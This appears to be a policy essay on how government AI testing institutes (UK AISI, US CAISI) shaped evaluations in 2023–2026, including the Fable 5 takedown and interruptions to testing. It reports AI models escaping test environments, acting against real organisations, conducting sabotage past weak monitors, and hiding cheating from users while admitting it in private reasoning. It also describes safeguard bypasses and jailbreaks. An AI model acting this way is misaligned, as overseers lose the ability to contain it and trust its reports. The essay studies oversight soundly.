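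Many of the problems with Inspect Evals came from the original benchmarks. Abbas and colleagues found that the published code often had bugs and researchers often left out settings needed to reproduce their scores. Volunteers therefore checked each new version by running it on a leading model, comparing the result with the published one, and investigating any difference of more than 5%.

To save money, they often ran only 10–20% of the questions, or as many as $100 would buy. This makes the check unreliable, because a correct version can fail by chance and a faulty one can pass. For example, suppose a model's true score on a large benchmark is 50% and the 5% limit means percentage points. On a random sample of 100 questions, a correct version would fall outside the limit about 27% of the time.

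In September 2025, six AISI staff and two from CAISI sent detailed feedback to the maintainers of the test collection. Some tests crashed. Others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or the model cheated unnoticed. Silent failures are worse, since a broken tool can make a dangerous model look harmless. Users didn't fully trust the collection and ran their own checks, repeating work it was meant to save them. An update to outside software had stopped some tests from running, and similar updates could change results without anyone noticing.

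Arcadia Impact described these complaints in an appeal for $50,000, so it had a reason to stress them. It also quoted praise from AISI researchers, one of whom called the collection "transformative" for their team. But the staff shortage was real. Arcadia had asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time people, up from 1.5, and received funding for 1.2. It needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most requests promptly and expected to have fewer than 45.

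The $50,000 came from individual donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave $10,000 and argued that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions. By September 2026 the project accepted code only from approved contributors and asked everyone else to report bugs instead.

### The state and the programmer

A government sponsor offers neutrality and steady money. Neutrality matters because a company may not want its safety results to depend on a competitor's software. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes security-testing software for AI, and would build its technology into an OpenAI product. AISI sells no models, so developers had less reason to worry that Inspect would be built into a competitor's product. Inspect's MIT licence also lets anyone copy and change the code, which Allaire (2024), in *Case Study*, presented as a way to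 build trust.

A non-profit can offer much the same independence from the large developers. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs so that the industry would see Petri's results as neutral. EleutherAI and Stanford were also independent of the large developers before AISI existed.

Government funding was steady enough to build Inspect and keep it going for more than two years. When Apollo switched to Inspect, it was counting on the team to maintain the software for "at least a few years". But public funding could also fall short, even when the sums were tiny by AISI's standards. Funding for Inspect Evals was cut less than a year into Arcadia's work under contract. Arcadia valued all its work up to then at about £110,000.

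Much of the rest of Inspect's success was due to Allaire, who had founded RStudio, a company whose tools many data scientists use, and built Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI. Apollo's initial doubts about switching to Inspect faded because of how the team behaved. With a less able team, a government could have spent the same money on software that METR and Apollo ignored. Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, so the project no longer depends on AISI alone.

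AISI still contributed more than a salary. It ran thousands of tests, so Allaire's team had demanding users in the same building, and it chose to release Inspect. If Allaire had spent the sabbatical at METR, evaluators might have had a similar tool at about the same time. But METR didn't receive its first large grant until five months after Inspect came out, and might have struggled to pay for a team to support software that other organizations used.

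## Did government involvement make evaluations carry more weight?

A test result matters more if people act on it. Government institutes could have helped evaluation by getting people to take results seriously, even where METR or a university could have produced the same ones. This legitimacy is hard to measure, but its effects should be visible in whether officials act on results, developers feel obliged to take part, other countries copy the institutes, and researchers see evaluation as a career.

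### From a hacking test to a letter from ministers

The best-documented case of officials acting on a result began when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. According to The Decoder, it got through an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

On 15 April, the Technology Secretary and the Security Minister warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that AI could now do hacking work that had previously needed rare expertise. The Record reports that they cited AISI's evaluation. At the same time, Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), urged organisations to raise their security standards, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*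 (2026). A week later, the communications regulator, Ofcom, also cited AISI's evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services, and called continued investment in cyber defence critical.

AISI's finding therefore reached companies through a regulator less than three weeks after the model's announcement. This happened quickly because AISI already had connections across government. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes close work with the NCSC and defence science agencies. AISI tracks how fast hacking abilities are improving, and the NCSC and others turn this into advice for businesses. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. METR could have run a similar test, but it would have had to find its own way to reach the same officials.

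Anthropic's own warnings about the model might have prompted a letter even if AISI had not tested it. But some researchers, including the security technologist Bruce Schneier, cautioned that early claims could overstate the immediate threat. Because AISI had run its own test, ministers did not have to rely on Anthropic's word.

Ofcom and the government passed on AISI's finding more fully than its caveats. AISI had stressed limitations that made comparison with real attacks difficult. Ofcom described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting weaknesses than earlier models, then called this "a clear escalation". The government's own notice described the model's capabilities as substantially greater.

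The letters also gave advice, which businesses could ignore. When the UK government introduced AISI in 2023, it expected a better understanding of AI's risks to inform its regulatory framework, but AISI's tests have influenced warnings more than law.

### Nine promises at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 opened with the taskforce's demonstrations, including Apollo's insider-trading agent. The government had also published a discussion paper containing previously classified information. Hogarth credits this effort to ground the summit in evidence with getting nine leading companies to agree to let governments test their next models before and after release, and with getting the prime minister to make the taskforce permanent as AISI.

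The timing supports only part of this claim. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised access by June, so the demonstrations can't have persuaded them. The demonstrations may have helped increase the number of companies promising access to nine, though a summit hosted by a prime minister would put pressure on companies even without them.

Company leaders warmly endorsed the new institute, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about catastrophic risks from AI. LeCun complained of "methodologically dubious studies" in AI safety and hoped the institute would supply hard data. His support suggests that a government tester could win over people who distrusted the existing field.

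Companies did not always submit to the tests they had endorsed. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the social effects of data and AI, cites reports in *Safety first?* (2024) that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested to their latest models by May 2024. AISI had begun testing unreleased models by then, so the promises had some effect, but most of these companies evidently did not feel bound by them.

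Two years later, all five leading American developers had agreements with CAISI. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that much of the industry saw CAISI as the natural government contact for testing. The events of June 2026 gave developers another reason to cooperate.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of trusted partners in cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and company staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites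 a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected.

Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called them. The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and concluded that it was possible to bypass some of the safeguards, according to The CyberWire (2026). The next day the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

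Officials acted on a test within about a day, but a private company had run it and an intelligence agency had checked it. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence, and describes the decision as the result of a struggle among advisers and business leaders the president listened to.

The government seems to have lacked a neutral comparison of Fable with other models, which CAISI could have made in a few days before the government acted. Amazon had shown that a bypass existed, but its importance depended on what an attacker would gain from it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do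 the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

CAISI played a larger part in the settlement. Its head, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

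If CAISI thought even the old safeguards were that strong, its judgement conflicted with the reason for taking the model down. Outsiders can't check this, because CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Transformer attributes the reopening to pressure from the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff, so CAISI's tests may have mainly justified a decision others had already made.

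CAISI's exclusion from policy discussions may partly explain its weak position. Gold reports that some time after the May agreements, the White House told it to step back and stay out of meetings between agencies. Some officials wanted the National Security Agency to handle testing, while others thought only CAISI had the right staff. By November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this could lead the centre to change or tone down its findings, while others hoped it would bring prominence and money. Both could happen, since being closer to the president would have helped CAISI in June but might give the public less reason to believe its findings.

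After the takedown, Anthropic promised to give the US government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had already worked with American testers for nearly two years. But one person familiar with the episode told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

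That September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, even though AISI had a better published record than CAISI on the company's models. Transformer notes that the system card for Fable and Mythos lists several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. A single refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that developers cooperate more because a government can stop a release than because its tests are good.

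### Institutes in other countries

Other governments quickly set up institutes modelled on AISI. techUK (2024), a British trade association, notes that the American, Canadian, German, Japanese and Singaporean governments endorsed AISI when it was announced. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists seven more institutes within two years, in the US, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India.

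There is good evidence that Britain influenced at least some of these institutes. Whittaker's *AI Safety Institutes*, summarising a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the first institutes, in the UK, the US and Japan. But Opinio Juris calls AISI the only well-resourced one, so adding seven more institutes did not increase testing in proportion.

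Members of the international network began testing models together in November 2024. They used Meta's Llama 3.1, which they could test without the developer's permission because anyone could download its weights. A later round covered several languages, and a third, in July 2025, tested agents. Joint tests can reveal when two teams get different scores from the same model because their prompts or software differ. They also let a small institute contribute, for example with tests in its own language, without building a full testing programme.

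The network has since agreed on good practice. The AI Security Institute reports that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to replicate the results, and should state their uncertainties if they draw conclusions about the real world. They should also choose between measuring the best a model can do and how it would perform in ordinary use. University researchers could have written the same advice, but ten governments are better placed to make it a standard. It is too early to tell whether they have.

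The International AI Safety Report involved more countries than the network. Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission a review of the scientific evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AISI provided the secretariat, and an advisory panel included representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025.

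The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* gave evaluation research an official audience that few individual papers could reach. It also gave governments a frank account of the field's weaknesses. The interim version concluded that benchmarking and red-teaming could help to reduce risks but that all current methods had limitations. AISI's contribution was organisational. Bengio brought scientific standing to the project, and the range of governments on the panel made it hard for officials to dismiss the report as one country's view.

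### A career in testing

The evidence on careers is mostly about recruitment to AISI. In July 2023 a potential recruit doubted that the taskforce would attract someone like Geoffrey Irving, who was leading a safety team at Google DeepMind at the time. Irving joined within eight months. By February 2024 AISI had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Hogarth had prominently announced each senior appointment and invited researchers to apply to work with the new appointees, so AISI was clearly using its early hires to attract others.

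Some researchers treated government work as temporary. David Krueger, an academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to university work after six months. Temporary posts may still have helped the field if people were more willing to try evaluation because they could return to their old careers.

Government jobs were never the only way into the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reports that by mid-2024 many developers had dedicated evaluation teams and a third-party industry was growing. CAISI's experience also shows that an official title is not enough to attract and keep people. It had about 30 staff in 2026 and struggled to keep a director, and one policy expert told Gold that "you have to be a missionary to do this job".

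### When a test looks like approval

Giving evaluations more weight could do harm if it makes weak tests look reassuring. Between January and April 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society for *Under the radar?*. The institute concluded that evaluations were useful for exploring what models could do but could not establish that a model, or a product built on it, was safe. Interviewees also said that results might not change companies' practices or release decisions.

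Some of the reasons were technical. A developer could train its model on the test questions, or choose the tests it expected to pass. It could also change the model after testing, so the public used a different version from the one the institute had examined. More fundamentally, safety depends on who uses a model, with what tools and for what purpose. AISI can't know every way people will use a general-purpose model, whereas a drug regulator knows roughly how patients will take a new medicine.

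In *Safety first?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute objected on political grounds that voluntary testing suited companies. Companies could decide when to give access, and AISI could not block a release or set conditions for one. Many evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute thought existing methods served companies better than the public or regulators. The institute wanted AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to obtain models and training data and to keep unsafe products off the market.

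Parts of this criticism are out of date. By 2025, AISI had much deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed flaws the institutes found. But those fixes improved safeguards on products the companies intended to release, so they do not address the complaint about release decisions.

AISI replies that it does not certify models. It doesn't aim to designate any system as "safe" and describes testing as a young science without established standards, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. This is a fair account of AISI's intentions, but AISI can't control how others use its tests. Anthropic cited testing by AISI and the US government when it defended Fable's safeguards. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI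 World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. He publicly described official analysis as leading to approval, which is what the critics feared.

How reassuring a clean result should be depends on the strength of the test. Suppose testers look for a universal jailbreak and find none. Let *p* be the chance, before the test, that one exists, and *d* the chance that the testers would find it if it did. After the clean result,

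**chance that a jailbreak exists = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)**

If the chance *p* that a model has a universal jailbreak is 80% before testing, and a short test has a 30% chance of finding an existing one, a clean result lowers the chance that one exists only to 74%. A clean result from a thorough test, with a 90% chance of finding it, lowers that chance to 29%. (The 80%, 30% and 90% figures are invented.) After either result, a company could truthfully announce that government experts had found no universal jailbreak.

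To tell these cases apart, readers need to know how much time and access the testers had, but they often can't find out. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports it examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model. It proposes a standard form covering these points and the test's scope, methods and review.

Secrecy about the testing rules makes the problem worse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions. The same caution should apply to official tests whose rules outsiders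 cannot read.

An evaluation can carry weight in a decision that isn't legitimate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats an arrangement as legitimate if its decisions are publicly justified in terms that the people affected could reasonably accept. The Fable takedown fell short of that standard, since Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Amazon's test carried great weight in the takedown, but hardly anyone affected could judge whether it should have.

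### Where the standing came from

Foreign governments and the largest developers endorsed AISI at its launch, before it could have built much of a record. Its early standing came from the British government, the summit and the people it had recruited.

Alarming models also drew officials' attention without much help from testers. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to submit models for classified testing. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, says the release of Mythos partly motivated the order. Former congressman Brad Carson told Gold that "nobody" in Congress had considered AI regulation an immediate priority six months earlier. Since then, AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked real systems.

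METR drew attention to evaluation without any official endorsement. Its charts of time horizons summarised hundreds of test results as a trend that a minister or journalist could understand, and they were widely quoted. AISI borrowed the method for its hacking tests and could report the results directly to the officials responsible for cyber defence.

The British and American governments both reacted strongly to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models, which suggests that the abilities themselves were the main reason officials acted. British officials used AISI's measurements to explain the danger to businesses. American officials relied on Amazon and the National Security Agency, even though CAISI had tested the model. Without AISI, British ministers would probably still have warned businesses about Mythos, but would have had to rely more on Anthropic's own account of what it could do.

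## What happened when government involvement was cut or interrupted?

Government testing of AI was interrupted three times between June and October 2026. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, AISI paused its most dangerous tests, and the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI. The difference in size between the two institutes allows a fourth comparison. Social scientists call such cases natural experiments because no researcher planned the change. All four comparisons are imperfect because other things changed at the same time.

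### What a smaller budget explains

In mid-2026, AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer reported that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This difference is consistent with larger institutes finding more.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) has four sections on AISI's work and none on CAISI's. The AISI sections cover hacking, sabotage, how easily a monitor can catch the model misbehaving, and safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

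AISI also appears in the Fable and Mythos card, according to Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the document. In one AISI test, the model succeeded in more than 60% of its sabotage attempts against a weak monitor, which did little better than chance at detecting them.

CAISI's absence could partly be luck. Suppose that CAISI, with about a third of AISI's staff, finds a third as many flaws. It would then supply a quarter of the two institutes' total, and

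**chance that none of *k* findings comes from CAISI = 0.75^k**

if the findings are independent. With four findings the chance is 32%, and with twelve it is 3%. A card that describes only a handful of findings therefore can't show that CAISI is worse than its size would suggest.

In an earlier card, for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI a section each on hacking tests. CAISI was already much smaller than AISI then, so its size can't explain why its section had disappeared by July. However, CAISI's position in Washington had changed between April and July.

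Secrecy is one likely reason. President Trump's order of 2 June told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers, according to the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI can't publish a result until the director shares it, and may not be free to publish it even then.

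Politics has also interrupted government involvement. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The administration then delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, and CAISI played only a peripheral part. American officials therefore had a say in the release, even though no American government tester has a section in the model's card.

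AISI may also have received credit for some of CAISI's work, because the two institutes have an agreement to share research and testing. CAISI had also found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, when it had no budget advantage either. I think the missing section is much better evidence of a change in what CAISI could publish than of the limits of a small budget.

### Who spoke when CAISI could not

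The Wall Street Journal first reported on 9 June that the White House had restrained CAISI. CAISI kept testing, so the change affected what the public could learn more than what the government knew. Comparing what outsiders could read about a model before and after the change is therefore a useful way to judge its effect.

Little evaluation of Chinese models was lost. CAISI had published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In July, the AI Security Institute published its own study of open-weight models. The institute found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

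AISI also published a joint assessment with CAISI that month. They found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Some of CAISI's work therefore still reached the public, through a British website, within weeks of the restriction. The White House may have made an exception because the model was Chinese, because the result put American companies ahead, or because the assessment was joint and preliminary rather than a report of CAISI's own. CAISI also kept producing guidance, including the draft on uplift studies that NIST later put out for comment.

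AISI would probably have published its July study even if CAISI had not stopped. It had written about the risks of open-weight models in August 2025, and the study continued an existing series of measurements. Open-weight models are also the easiest gap to fill, since nobody needs permission to test them.

For the American model GPT-5.6, the public still had results from METR, Apollo, AISI, Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Together these covered most of what CAISI would have tested. But they did not show what the American government's own testers thought, which mattered in June when the government blocked Fable 5. The public learned of CAISI's favourable view of Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from it.

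Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the restriction on 26 June. In a letter to two White House officials, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's public work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. He also credited CAISI with helping companies and non-governmental researchers monitor AI themselves. Budd accepted that the NSA had an important role and wanted it to work with CAISI.

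The letter pointed to a delayed harm. If researchers build on CAISI's reports, a gap in publication in 2026 could slow work in 2027. However, Budd gave no example of a test or method that exists because of a CAISI report. The letter also praised America's "healthy and competitive ecosystem" of AI researchers and benchmarking organisations, and a healthier ecosystem should depend less on one office of about 30 people.

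Nobody can know how many reports CAISI would otherwise have released. The two on DeepSeek that Budd cited came out seven months apart. At that pace, a pause of a few months would have kept only one or two reports from the public. The number could be much higher if CAISI had also planned to report on American models after its new agreements in May.

### AISI's pause in hacking tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation on 1 October.

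The pause was in one way a cleaner experiment than the restriction on CAISI, because AISI kept its staff, budget and software and mainly gave up one kind of work. If outside hacking tests had collapsed during the pause while other tests continued, that would have suggested that the field relied heavily on AISI for them.

AISI published less. Its blog has at least six posts from July, three from August and September together, and six from the first 26 days of October. One of the three was the report on the incident. AISI had published at least five posts in August and September 2025, so a summer lull may not explain the whole drop. The difference between five and three is too small to show much, particularly as staff were busy investigating and posts often appear long after the work they describe.

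The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported one new model evaluation in those two months, on 28 September, three days before most testing resumed. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software that the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The pause therefore delayed certain tests but did not stop AISI from studying dangerous behaviour in a simulated setting.

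Other evaluators are a poor control group because many of them had the same problem. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that models had broken out of, or reached beyond, the companies' own test environments. Anyone who ran hacking tests that summer had a reason to tighten security, whatever AISI did. AISI's absence would not necessarily explain a drop in private companies' hacking tests in August, and an increase might have been a response to better models.

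AISI's handling of the incident also contributed to evaluation science. It advised other evaluators to justify internet access in each case instead of granting it by default, to watch tests as they run, and to design them on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions. In October AISI followed this with a study of why the behaviour had occurred. The institute ran fewer tests for two months, but a count of evaluations would miss the safety advice it produced in that time.

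### Models that AISI did not see

In the last interruption, which was not public at first, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September without giving it to AISI. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Ticong noted that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI.

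On 24 September, Politico reported a likely reason. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was one of the two officials Budd had written to in June. An administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy did not prevent AISI from testing GPT-5.6 before its release in July.

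On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI lost access for 17 days, which matches the time between the two newspaper reports. The gap was about 40 days if counted from Mythos 5.1, whose system card is dated 1 September.

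At least three models, Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, were reportedly released during that longer period without AISI testing them first. The last two launched on 22 September, along with a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relied on Politico's account for these later models, which neither company had confirmed by the time of publication.

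System cards show which outsiders took part in testing. The table lists testers mentioned in the table of contents or summary of three cards, so it may omit some mentioned only in the body.

| System card | Government testers | Private testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | CAISI, AISI | Irregular, Apollo |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | Irregular, Apollo, METR, SecureBio |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None | METR |

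Comparing two cards from the same company is a fairer way to judge the effect of AISI's absence. The summary of Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Opus 5 listed five measures of hacking ability as well as AISI's tests on simulated networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes four of those five measures and has no section on AISI's networks. The remaining measures mostly concern finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks, while the missing network tests show whether a model can string many steps together to take over a network.

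AISI's exclusion is the obvious explanation for the loss of its network tests, but there are others. AISI was in the middle of its own pause, so it might not have run its riskiest hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 even with access. Anthropic also dropped a fifth measure, Irregular's set of long hacking tasks called CyScenarioBench, although the White House had not asked anyone to avoid Irregular's tests. Anthropic may have had its own reasons for reporting fewer long hacking tests that month, such as the recent incidents or a lack of time.

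American officials may have run similar tests themselves. The White House said it wanted to review new models first, so some agency presumably examined Mythos 5.1, but the summary of the card mentions no such review. A test's absence from a card can therefore mean that nobody ran it or that someone ran it in secret.

### What AISI had been supplying

The GPT-5.6 card, which predates the interruption, better shows what a card would lack without AISI, because several outside testers evaluated the same model.

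Others did work similar to AISI's for some kinds of test. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month. Like AISI, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. It also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single high-end chip. AISI still found jailbreaks in every round, so its testing evidently added something, but OpenAI would still have had outside attackers without it.

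AISI's tests added more on hacking, where they suggested a larger improvement than Irregular's tests did. Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, was equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. Its success rate on CyScenarioBench was 28%, about three percentage points higher than GPT-5.5's. On AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

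AISI was the only outside group with a section on monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. In one test, researchers asked models for impossibly good results on machine-learning tasks to see whether they would cheat. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol often described its strategy as cheating, but it then played this down or left it out when reporting to the user. In another test, monitors that could read the model's reasoning caught unwanted behaviour much more reliably than monitors that saw only its actions. Apollo studied the related problem of models deliberately underperforming, but did not answer the question of monitorability.

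Without AISI, therefore, that card would still have an outside tester for almost every broad subject except monitorability. It would also lose the network attacks and one of several groups that attacked the safeguards. It would lose nothing on biology or AI research, which SecureBio and METR covered.

The Mythos 5.1 card still covered monitorability and hacking, but Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It found that the model was among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. It took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. METR's outside tests supported Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Having to rely mostly on Anthropic's own tests is a real loss for anyone who thinks companies should not evaluate the models they sell.

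AISI could not make up for this by waiting. At first Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations. The public version, Fable 5.1, uses the same underlying model, but its extra safeguards block many of the hacking tasks AISI would want to set. AISI could use it to measure how well the safeguards held, but could learn much less about the model's full ability.

AISI did manage to test GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. Its results appeared 25 days after the date on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Tests of a public model can still lead to fixes, as they did for ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but results published that late can't help the public judge a model before its release.

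None of the companies delayed a launch so that AISI could take part. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 even though it had just raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, from "very low" to "low". This is fairly good evidence that developers did not consider AISI's tests a condition for release. It is weaker evidence about whether the tests are useful, because a company can skip a useful test when its own government asks it to.

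By 26 October, AISI's blog had no new evaluation of an American model released since the reported reversal, but two weeks is too short a period to conclude much from that.

### One missed test and three years of work

A short interruption shows the marginal effect of testing, which is what one more round adds when everything from the earlier rounds is still in place. It doesn't show the cumulative effect of all the rounds, including the tools, trained staff and habits that came with them. In the September episode, AISI lost its early access for a few weeks, but METR still had Inspect, and Anthropic's 2025 changes to its safeguards remained.

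GPT-6 Astra probably benefited from AISI's earlier attacks on OpenAI's safeguards, whether or not AISI saw the model before its release. When preparing Astra, OpenAI checked that the model could resist jailbreaks from previous rounds of testing, which had included AISI's. OpenAI also wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that its regular private red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques from one model to the next. The same should be true of AISI, which had been attacking OpenAI's safeguards since 2025.

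A simple model shows how far apart the two effects can be. Imagine that a developer's safeguards begin with 100 flaws. In each round of testing, AISI finds a share *a* of the flaws that are left, and other testers then find a share *b* of the remainder. The developer fixes them all, and the fixes carry over to the next model. After *n* rounds,

**flaws left = 100 × ((1 − a) × (1 − b))ⁿ**

Suppose AISI finds 20% each time and the others find 10% (again, invented figures).

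| Invented scenario | Flaws left after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| AISI takes part in every round | 3.7 |
| AISI misses only the tenth round | 4.7 |
| AISI never exists | 34.9 |
| AISI never exists, and others find 20% instead of 10% | 10.7 |

Missing the tenth round leaves about one extra flaw, compared with 31 if AISI had never existed and nobody had replaced it. Multiplying the loss from one missed round by ten gives only about 9, because the early rounds found far more flaws than the tenth. Someone who saw only the September interruption would greatly underestimate AISI's contribution in this case.

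In the last row, other testers work harder because AISI isn't there. AISI's absence then leaves only 7 extra flaws, and multiplying by ten gives an overestimate. Over three years, developers could have hired more private testers and donors could have given METR more money, but nobody could have done much of either between 1 September and 11 October.

The model also depends on old fixes staying useful. If each new AI model had entirely new flaws, the fixes from nine earlier rounds would no longer help, and one missed round would show AISI's whole effect on flaws. Old fixes probably keep some of their value. A jailbreak that relies on an odd string of characters may stop working with the next AI model, but a better classifier design can stay useful through several, and software and trained staff last even longer.

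Relationships and precedents also build up over time, though they can be lost faster than software. When the White House dropped its request in October, AISI did not have to negotiate with OpenAI from the beginning, because it already had contacts, secure procedures and years of shared work that a new institute would have lacked. But the request also set a precedent, and OpenAI and Anthropic now know that sharing a model with AISI may put them at odds with their own government. If that makes either company more hesitant next time, AISI will have lost more than the tests it missed in those 40 days.
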